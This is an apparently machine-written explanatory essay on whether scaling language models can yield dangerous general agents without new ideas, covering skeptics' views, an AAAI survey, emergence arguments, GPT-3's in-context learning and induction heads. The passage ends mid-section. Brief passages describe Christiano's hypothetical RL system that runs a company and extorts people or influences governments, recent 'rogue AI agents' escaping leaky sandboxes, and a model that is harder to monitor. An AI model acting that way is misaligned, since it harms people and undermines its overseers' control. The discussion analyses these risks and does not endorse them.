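# Unexpected abilities from scaling AI, and the claim that dangerous agents need new ideas

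## The claim that AI needs new ideas, and the objection from scaling

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Since about 2018, AI companies have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power, a practice called scaling. Along the way, the models have gained abilities that no one programmed into them, such as translating languages and writing software. Some researchers expect that further scaling, plus ordinary engineering, will produce systems that match people at most mental work and could do great harm if they pursued the wrong goals. Others think present methods have a limit that AI can't pass without a fundamentally new idea.

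The disagreement affects how urgent AI safety is. If dangerous systems require a new idea, the world probably has time, and the idea would serve as a warning when it came. When such systems arrive would depend mostly on money if they require only bigger computers. People who doubt that new ideas are needed often point out that scaling has already produced abilities few people expected, so perhaps nobody is in a good position to say what it cannot produce.

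### How a language model learns

Training begins with an enormous collection of text, which software cuts into tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word. The model reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that gave the right token a 25% chance gets a penalty of about 1.39, and one that gave it 90% gets about 0.11. The average penalty over all $T$ tokens is the loss:

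$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model consists of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, and makes it. These changes accumulate over trillions of tokens. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The base model picks up grammar, chemistry and much else without being explicitly taught them, because they help it predict the next token.

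Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters used in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. As scale grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to that curve and use it to forecast the loss of a model they have not yet trained.

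A company can use the formula to forecast quite precisely how well its next model will predict text, but not whether the model will be able to do a particular task, such as arithmetic. A small drop in average loss might come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from a few tokens, such as the answer to a sum, that the smaller model always got wrong and the larger one gets right.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and a reward for success strengthens the behavior that led to it. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. RL has taken a growing share of training since 2024, which complicates the argument about scaling. "Scaling alone" means increasing scale while the architecture (the layout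 of the network), the training objective and the kind of data stay essentially the same. RL adds a new objective, so an ability that appears after heavy RL cannot be clearly attributed to scaling alone.

### The ceiling claim and its holders

The ceiling claim is that current AI methods cannot produce dangerous general agents without a fundamentally new idea. An agent is "dangerous" here if it competently and persistently pursues goals across many domains, in ways that people did not intend and could not easily stop. The argument has three premises.

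1. A dangerous general agent needs some capacity that present models lack, such as a dependable internal model of the world or the ability to keep learning from experience.
2. Present methods will not produce that capacity at any scale that anyone can afford.
3. Ordinary refinements of present methods will not produce it either, so someone must first have a fundamentally new idea.

This argument is a reconstruction. The best-known skeptics mostly defend the second and third premises, usually as claims about human-level intelligence rather than danger, and they disagree about what is missing.

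Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit representations of objects and rules that a system can manipulate reliably. He has campaigned for such "neurosymbolic" world models for nearly a decade. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model builds and uses symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work. He cited a report that, while solving puzzle games, Astra kept compact notes on the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts. He wrote that nobody knows how robust that ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. By November he was again emphasizing reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus mostly discussed finance, but he also complained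 that the systems still follow instructions poorly, and allowed that some future AI may be better.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects text prediction as a route to intelligence. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that learn to predict the physical consequences of actions. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that he considers language models a dead end. He made the same case in Seoul on 12 October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argued that no one has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that drives itself everywhere, while any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most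 information about the real world is much harder to predict.

That concession weakens LeCun's argument somewhat if the subject is danger. A system that acts through computers may not need to drive a car, and programming is most of what it would need to break into other machines. His argument strongly supports the second premise for physical skill, but it supports the first premise less, because it is not obvious that dangerous agency requires physical skill.

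François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, thinks AI systems fall short in handling novelty. He has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a model that performs well because it has seen millions of similar examples may have little of it. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his complaint that OpenAI had delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can, by five to ten years through the industry's fixation on language models. Because the complaint dates from 2024, it is weak evidence of what Chollet thinks of the models of 2026.

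Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, is an unusual critic of language models because people who favor scaling so often quote him. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human expertise. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* gives his example of chess, where brute-force search on special hardware defeated programs full of chess knowledge. Yet in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called language models a poor starting point. He said they imitate what people have written, have no goal of their own, and have no way to learn from what happens after they act. In his view, a system that learns from human text relies on human knowledge, and one that learns continually from its own experience will eventually overtake it.

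So the four each point to a different gap. The research group AI Impacts keeps a longer list of arguments that current methods will not reach human-level AI, including works that support this conclusion without stating it. A skeptic can read this variety as a sign that present methods fall short in many ways at once. But closing one of the gaps would support one skeptic's view and count against another's, as Astra's notes seem to have begun to do.

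Skeptics who doubt that current methods lead to AGI also disagree about whether those methods are safe. LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers test them. Marcus, by contrast, told PBS in September that the companies' self-regulation is not enough (PBS News, 2026, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*), and in his post on Astra he worried that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

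A milder skepticism has also emerged that does not assume a ceiling. The philosopher Dan Williams calls it "responsible AI scepticism." In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) accepts that progress is rapid and that machines could in principle replicate human abilities. He doubts only that superintelligence will come as soon, or change the world as fast, as the people predicting it expect. He thinks the best skeptical arguments justify doubt only about speed and scale. If he is right, the claim that there is a ceiling is now harder to defend than this milder view.

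### What the experts' survey asked

The figure skeptics cite most often is that 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*). The society surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students, for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research.

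The wording covered more than language models, which makes the result more striking, but other features weaken it. Respondents chose the themes on which they answered detailed questions (55% chose reasoning, 31% chose robots and other embodied AI), so the 76% may well describe only those who chose AGI, not all 475. They also answered before the models of 2026 existed. Many also held a view close to Marcus's about what is missing. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level.

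The survey question was also about AGI rather than danger. A respondent could doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect it to produce a system that is very good at hacking but bad at almost all manual tasks. The separate questions on ethics and safety don't address this possibility, because they were about which ethical challenges were most pressing. Respondents most often named misinformation (75%) and privacy (59%). The survey is therefore relevant to the second premise of the ceiling claim but not the first. Even on the second premise, the AAAI's own experts were less settled than the 76% suggests. In their chapter on reasoning, they credit large pretrained models with "surprising abilities" and list as an open question whether human-level reasoning needs further breakthroughs.

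### What counts as a new idea

In November 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the possibility that the ceiling claim denies. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that can replicate human behavior but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would fill in many details about architecture and training, and would learn something from the fact that it worked, but they would not uncover a hidden principle of thought. Christiano put the chance that people would build it above 10%, partly because learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation had done surprisingly well over the previous thirty years compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think.

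Christiano expected a superhuman prosaic system to come from RL, and his example of how it could go wrong is a company that an RL system runs for profit. The company might make cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also influence governments or extort people, and its owners would have no ready way to train the system to pursue anything except the measurable reward. His concept of prosaic AI is therefore broader than scaling alone, since it includes RL and dangerous systems, and this difference has often led people to talk past one another.

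Whether it is reassuring to claim that dangerous agents need new ideas depends on what counts as a new idea. If any useful change of method counts, the claim is easy to defend, because every major advance has involved some, such as the transformer architecture of 2017, RL from human ratings, and training models to reason at length before answering. But the claim then gives no reassurance, since the field produces ideas of that size every year or two. A version that counts only a new theory of intelligence would be reassuring if it were true, but it is much easier to get wrong, because a dangerous agent made from familiar parts would refute it. Defending the first version therefore doesn't justify a skeptic in taking comfort from the second.

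Defenders of scaling have the opposite temptation, to call everything since 2017 "just scaling" and credit scaling with RL's successes. Astra shows how hard it can be to separate scaling from new ideas. Marcus regards its symbolic world models as the ingredient he had said was missing. If OpenAI's engineers designed them in, he has a case that a new idea was necessary. If they arose in training without anyone aiming for them, a method he thought inadequate produced them. Marcus noted in September that outsiders knew little about how the system works.

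### Steinhardt's argument from "More Is Different"

The fullest statement of the scaling objection predates all of this. It is "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, began in January 2022. The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a change in quantity can cause unexpected changes in kind. One of Steinhardt's examples is uranium, which sustains a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp.

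He then offered four examples from the history of AI. The earliest concerns storage. Warren Weaver proposed statistical machine translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first such model until 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, and until prices fell, hardly anyone could work with the 2.87 million sentences that IBM's model learned from. Next came computation: neural networks lose to simpler algorithms when data and computing power are scarce and pull far ahead when both are plentiful. Then, in 2020, GPT-3 showed that a large enough model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. (The writer Gwern Branwen had already drawn a bolder conclusion from GPT-3, the "scaling hypothesis", that continued scaling might be nearly enough for general intelligence.)

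The last example is "grokking", which Power and colleagues described in 2021. They trained small networks on artificial arithmetic and logic problems. After 1,000 steps, a network answered every training problem correctly but almost no new ones, as if it had memorized the answers. The researchers kept training it. Around 100,000 steps, its score on new problems began to climb, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

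Steinhardt dated these four shifts to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that surprises were becoming more common. Most machine learning researchers predict the future by extending current trends, but if one of those trends is that trends break, the method implies that its own predictions are unreliable. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) concluded that future systems will often acquire capabilities that nobody designed or intended, "simply as a result of scaling".

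The dates are weaker evidence than the argument needs. There are only four, and Steinhardt conceded in a footnote that his list probably suffers from selection effects and from people's tendency to remember recent events better, though he offered to bet on more transitions to come. Not every example shows the effect of scaling alone, either. Cheap storage made a different kind of translation program practical rather than improving an existing one. But the storage case also raises a problem for the third premise of the ceiling claim. The "new idea" behind statistical translation was almost forty years old by the time it worked, and IBM's researchers wrote that the true obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of text. The idea that AI supposedly lacks today may likewise have been published long ago and need better hardware to work.

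A reader also complained in the comments that the post's evidence shows qualitative shifts are hard to predict, but not that philosophical reasoning predicts them any better. Steinhardt answered that he did not rank philosophy above data and put his own mix at 70% data to 30% philosophy. The complaint still points to a limit of the objection from scaling, which shows that forecasts are unreliable but does not supply a better one.

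### Refutation or evidence

The unexpected abilities that scaling has produced do not refute the claim that dangerous agents need new ideas. Some people argue that they do, because scaling has passed every supposed limit so far. But a method can surprise everyone repeatedly and then stop, and scaling could produce many unexpected abilities without producing the one capacity that dangerous agency needs. Only a dangerous general agent built with current methods would refute the claim outright.

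The more modest argument uses unexpected abilities as evidence about how well experts can judge the limits of present methods. If experts judged those limits well, such abilities would be rare, so the more of them appear, the less confidence any stated limit deserves. Lovely (2026) takes roughly this position in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, arguing that nobody knows whether AI will keep getting better or when it will stop.

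Suppose, for illustration, that a skeptic is 80% sure she can judge the limits of present methods. If she can, the ceiling claim is true; if she can't, she gives it even odds. Her confidence in the claim is then $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%$. Then she sees a surprising result that is four times as likely if her judgment is bad as if it is good. Her odds of being a good judge drop from 4:1 to 1:1, and her confidence in the claim falls to 75%. A second surprise of the same strength lowers it to 60%. Further surprises of this kind can't push it below 50%, because they only count against her judgment, and she would give the claim even odds without it. Lowering her confidence further would take evidence about the missing capacity itself.

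Optimists also misjudge these methods, so their missed predictions should be counted too. LeCun gives the example of self-driving cars, which many people expected sooner.

Skeptics have five main replies. First, the surprises were narrow, confined to tasks such as coding and mathematics where answers are easy to check. Second, they were benign, since a model that translates well or solves puzzles threatens nobody. Third, they were predictable in hindsight, because better measurements would have shown the abilities coming. Fourth, much of the improvement came from new training methods or better data rather than from scale. Fifth, surprises elsewhere are not evidence about dangerous agency, because it differs in kind from anything that text prediction builds, a view that the researcher Steven Byrnes has defended in detail.

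Each reply is an attempt to shrink that factor of four, and how well it succeeds depends on the particular surprise. Four questions settle most of it:

1. Was scale all that changed? The cleanest evidence compares models that share an architecture, an objective and a kind of data and differ in size.
2. Who failed to foresee the result? A prediction that someone wrote down beforehand counts for far more than a memory of having been astonished, and it matters whether the people who were wrong were skeptics, professional forecasters or the developers themselves.
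3. How broad was the ability? A jump on one test might come from training on similar problems, which is a much less likely explanation when a model improves on many unrelated tasks.
4. Does it bear on dangerous agency? An ability can be broad and startling and still have little to do with the pursuit of unintended goals, while a fairly narrow one, such as skill at breaking into computers, can have a lot to do with it.

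## GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, the text it is given to continue. Steinhardt cited this ability, and it is the standard example of one that came from size rather than from a new method, so it matters what else had changed besides size.

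GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), kept most of the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from the year before. Both are transformers with the same training objective. The main change to the network was to attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In GPT-3, alternate layers attend only to nearby tokens, which saves computation. The training text changed more, growing from 40 gigabytes to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report. OpenAI added a filtered crawl of the web, two collections of books, and Wikipedia, and stopped filtering out languages other than English.

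This may not be due to scaling alone, but the paper also contains a comparison that isolates the effect of size much better. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (a 1,400-fold difference), each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. Apart from size, the models differ only in settings such as the learning rate, which engineers routinely adjust to the size of a network.

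### A task in the prompt

Suppose a user wants the model to restore words whose last two letters have moved to the front. She types:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
engard = garden
owwind = window
etplan =
```

If the model has picked up the pattern, it gives "planet" a high probability. This process, called in-context learning, doesn't change the model's parameters, so what the model learns doesn't carry over to a new prompt. The usual alternative in 2020 was fine-tuning, in which developers collect thousands of examples of one task and adjust the parameters to fit them.

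Brown and colleagues tested each model with an instruction and no examples ("zero-shot"), with one example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as would fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On word puzzles like the one above, GPT-3 got 3.7% right with no examples, 21.7% with one and 37.9% with a hundred. The task is harder for the model than it looks, because its input is split into tokens, which are chunks of words, rather than into separate letters.

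### Results by size

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Brown and colleagues reported, with 50 examples in the prompt for arithmetic and 100 for the word puzzle.

| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication | Rotated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
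| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 29.2 | 37.9 |

Accuracy on the word puzzle improves steadily with model size, but accuracy on arithmetic doesn't. On three-digit addition, it stays below 1% from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a more than fiftyfold increase. Extrapolating from those scores would have predicted a very low score for the largest model, which got 80%. That model, GPT-3, was right on about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums. The improvement looks sudden partly because there is no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

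To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the sums, the researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

It's less clear that GPT-3 learned to add from the prompt. With no examples, it got 76.9% of two-digit additions right, which is better than the 13-billion-parameter model did with fifty. The skill was evidently already in its parameters, and the examples mostly specified the task. GPT-3 probably did learn one of the word puzzles from the prompt. When the researchers inserted random symbols between the letters of a word, it recovered 8% of the words without examples and 67% with them, and hardly anyone writes text like that. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that "few-shot learning" covers both cases and that they couldn't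 say which applied to most tasks. The distinction doesn't matter much for the scaling argument, since both the stored skill and the ability to use examples grew with size.

The ability extended to many kinds of tasks. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose with model size in all three conditions, and fastest in the few-shot one. GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test from memory, while a specially trained system that could search 21 million documents got 68%. On analogy questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, it scored 65%, compared with 57% for the average applicant. When about 80 people tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

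GPT-3's performance was also uneven. It almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly, scoring 0.4% even with a hundred examples in the prompt. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On a reading test that involves numbers, it scored 36.5, against 89.1 for the best specialized system. The researchers noticed that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and that its longer texts lost coherence and contradicted themselves. A bug had also left some test questions in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much, so they rescored the model on the questions that seemed clean. They found little difference on most tests, and dropped several tests that the training text contained almost whole. Specialized systems were still better on most benchmarks, but no single model had previously done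 this many tasks passably without training for any of them.

### Who was surprised

OpenAI expected GPT-3's loss. Earlier work there had fitted a scaling law to smaller models, and GPT-3 stayed close to the curve over another hundredfold increase in computation. Brown and colleagues had also reasoned that, because in-context learning involves absorbing many skills into the parameters, it might improve with scale as strongly as the loss did, and they built GPT-3 to test this. They predicted the direction of the result but published no forecast of which tasks the model would be able to do. They also wrote in the GPT-3 paper that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested adding RL, human judgments or images.

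Some outsiders had predicted the opposite in writing. In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". They discussed LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Doubling model size had recently raised the score by 1.5 percentage points. A month later, GPT-3 scored 86.4% on the test, up from the previous record of 68.0%.

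Scale explains only part of this result, so it is not a clear defeat for the skeptics. GPT-3's prompt presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, so the model could infer that the answer had to be exactly one word. With the same prompt, the version with 2.7 billion parameters scored 78%, ten points more than the previous record-holder, which had 17 billion. Bisk and colleagues had extrapolated from the scores of models that were given no indication of what the test required. But the prompt helped only models that were large enough, and it cut the smallest model's score from 43% to 22%. Small models could not use the examples, and no trend in the older scores would have revealed that larger ones could.

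Other evidence of surprise comes from later accounts. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called GPT-3's behavior surprising and mostly absent in GPT-2. Participants in the workshop mentioned above found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. These accounts are weaker evidence than a forecast, because people often exaggerate their surprise afterward.

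Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gave the fullest interpretation of GPT-3 at the time. Like most people, Branwen had expected diminishing returns. Several large models from 2019 and early 2020 had led him to think that improvements from scaling were starting to fall short of the trend, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and still followed the trend. More striking to him, the model had learned how to learn, although it wasn't designed to do so. He asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen at that scale, and answered "Not that I know of."

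Branwen's explanation starts with what a model must learn to predict text well. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Letter frequencies reduce that to about 5, vocabulary to 3 or 4, and some grasp of how words go together to about 2. People need roughly 0.7. The last fractions of a bit are hard to gain. A model that always picks the right pronoun for Janelle, instead of guessing, improves its average by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who in a story is still alive helps even less. So small improvements late in training may require something like reasoning. He drew from this the "strong scaling hypothesis": given an architecture that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behavior, because that is the easiest way to predict varied data. He contrasted it with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind,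 in which researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one at a time and then scale each one.

One of his numbers is probably wrong. He calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have used base-2 logarithms for the first figure and natural logarithms for the second. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, and the drop is closer to a quarter. If so, the new abilities came with an even smaller change in loss than he thought, which if anything helps his case. He raised a larger difficulty himself. Perfect prediction might well require understanding, but a model anyone can afford may not reach that point, which might take more text than exists. GPT-3 made him more confident that it wouldn't take that much text, but he still said he did not know what the next large drop in loss would bring.

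### Induction heads

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic identified a mechanism behind at least some in-context learning. A transformer layer contains many attention heads. Each head scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one and copies information from those that score highest. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that work together. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached the word "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token:

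1. A head in an early layer copies into every position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the record "preceded by Mrs".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the current token, "Mrs", with all these records and finds the match at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

In general, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the pair of heads predicts B after the next A. This works even for random tokens that never appeared together before this text, so it is a procedure rather than a memorized list of word pairs. It normally needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

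By itself this only copies, but a head that matches similar items, rather than identical ones, can do more. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the test for copying random tokens and also help with other tasks. One helps translate between English, French and German. Another was tested on a made-up list in which lines pairing a month with an animal were labeled 0, lines pairing a month with a fruit were labeled 1, and so on. It directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category, even when the words were different. A user who puts examples in a prompt relies on something close to this.

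The researchers followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly and early, typically after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using context, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 afterward, when the models typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. A small downside was that the models became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" in a Harry Potter passage, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

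Timing alone doesn't prove that the heads cause in-context learning, so the team ran experiments to test it. When they altered a one-layer network so that a single head could see the preceding token directly, it gained the in-context learning that one-layer networks otherwise lack. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models, the team had only correlations, and they called their evidence for the general claim "preliminary and indirect".

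One of their findings seems to conflict with GPT-3's results. Prediction improved about as much between the 50th and the 500th token in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, whereas in GPT-3's family the larger models benefited much more from examples. The two measures probably capture different things. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so their later gains start from a lower loss and are harder to make. And very little ordinary text requires a reader to work out a new task, so a large difference in that skill could easily be hidden in the average.

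### The data and the architecture

Induction heads explain how a transformer can learn from its prompt, but not why training should produce them. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labeled images, then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorizing the labels. For the test, they chose two characters the model had never seen and randomly labeled one 0 and the other 1. They showed the model four examples of each, then asked it to label one more. Because the characters were new and their labels random, the model could get this right only by using the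 examples it had just been shown.

The transformers learned to use earlier examples in a sequence only if the training data was "bursty", meaning that a character that appeared once in a sequence was likely to appear there again, and included many different characters, most of them rare. These conditions make memorizing slow and looking back at earlier examples useful. Text meets both conditions. An unusual surname, for example, may appear in only one book in ten thousand, but many times in that book.

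In these first experiments, models that learned from context failed to memorize, and the reverse. Large language models obviously do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by making some characters much more common than others, so that the character of rank $x$ appeared with probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all characters are equally common, and the model learned only from context. With a large $\alpha$, it mostly memorized the common characters. Around $\alpha = 1$, it did both well, and word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow that curve. According to the paper, the best value may depend on how one trains the model.

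Architecture mattered as well. The team repeated the experiment with two older designs, a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. They matched the parameter count and depth and tried many settings, but neither design ever beat chance. This casts some doubt on Branwen's view that recurrent networks would probably have worked at GPT-3's scale, only less efficiently. It doesn't refute him, since the networks were tiny and he had much more computation in mind. But it suggests that in-context learning depended on the architecture as well as on scale, and that equally large networks of another kind might have lacked it.

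### Revisions since 2025

Later work has mostly confirmed that induction heads matter and has added detail. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the mechanism to a network of two attention layers with one head each, trained on artificial pairs of items and labels. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of removing induction heads from standard language models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way to do the task.

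Other researchers have found heads that represent the task itself by producing a "function vector", a pattern of activity that stands for something like "give the opposite of this word". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined models from 70 million parameters upward and concluded that these heads and induction heads are distinct but correlated mechanisms. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract variables rather than particular words, and proposes that their output can be thought of as function vectors. If so, plain copying explains less of in-context learning than Olsson and colleagues suspected, but the more abstract heads still work by finding a pattern and continuing it.

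### How much of it was scale

The basic mechanism, induction heads, did not need scale, since a network with two attention heads can have it. GPT-2 had also shown traces of the ability to learn from examples, so in terms of mechanism GPT-3 had much more of an old ability rather than a new one. But scale determined what the mechanism was useful for. Among models with the same design and training text, examples in the prompt made the smallest do worse on LAMBADA and the largest do much better. Even a researcher who fully understood induction heads in 2019 would have had no obvious way to predict which tasks a model with 175 billion parameters could do with them.

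The skeptic can make a better reply by pointing to the architecture. The transformer was a new idea in 2017, and if Chan's result holds for larger networks, in-context learning depended on it, so scaling just any design would not have been enough. But nobody invented the transformer for this purpose. Researchers who wanted networks to learn from a few examples had spent years designing special training in which the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that memorizing them was useless. GPT-3 gained a version of the same ability from training on ordinary text. It would have been wrong to infer from the difficulty of the problem that it needed a dedicated method, and the third premise of the ceiling claim rests on inferences of that kind.

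GPT-3 is less relevant to danger. It continued text and did not pursue goals, and whatever it learned from a prompt lasted for at most 2,048 tokens. This is only a weak answer to Sutton, who wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions. But in-context learning means that a model's behavior can change after its developers have finished training and testing it. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that this makes a model harder to predict after a long prompt. They also considered whether in-context learning might hide a "mesa-optimizer", an optimization process that arises inside a network and might pursue its own aims, but they saw no evidence of one.

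## Limits that skeptics named in advance

When a skeptic predicts that larger models will still fail at some task, anyone can later check both the prediction and the reason for it. The prediction can be wrong even if the reason is right, because a model may learn the task and still have the deeper weakness the skeptic identified. Optimists also repeat skeptics' failed predictions more often than their successful ones, so a list of limits that models have passed can't show how often skeptics are wrong. Such a list is more useful for showing what it took to get past each limit.

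### The word-sense test

In the Word in Context (WiC) test, a model has to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" might refer to a river bank in one and a savings bank in the other. Guessing gets 50% right. GPT-3, trained with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, did no better when given one example in the prompt.

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design may have limited its ability to learn to compare two passages, because it processes text from left to right and learns only by predicting the next token. They suggested training a model of about the same size that could use context from both directions.

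That change turned out to be unnecessary. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, still scored at chance. Google's PaLM also reads from left to right and predicts the next token. Its accuracy jumped between the version with 62 billion parameters and $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and the version with 540 billion and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. The larger version, which used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, scored above chance.

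PaLM and GPT-3 come from different companies and were trained on different text, so comparing them is slightly imprecise. Comparing the two PaLM models is much more precise, because they share a design and were trained on the same amount of text. There was also no trend from which the result could have been predicted. GPT-3 scored about 55% on a practice portion of the test with many examples in its prompt, but the score didn't rise with model size, and the advantage disappeared on the official test.

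There are two reasons to be cautious about PaLM's gain on WiC. First, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) had already complained in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the GPT-3 paper used a very poor prompt for WiC, so part of the gain may have come from skill at guessing what a badly worded question meant. Second, Brown and colleagues had suggested a plausible way past the limit, though it would have been easy to mistake it for the only way. Wei and colleagues mention UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters that learned partly by restoring damaged text. It roughly matched GPT-3 on a group of language tests that includes WiC, using a fifth of the computation, so a different training objective may well have helped.

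### Physical common sense

LeCun made a much bolder prediction in a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT 5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. This is obvious to anyone, but he believed that no text in the world explains it.

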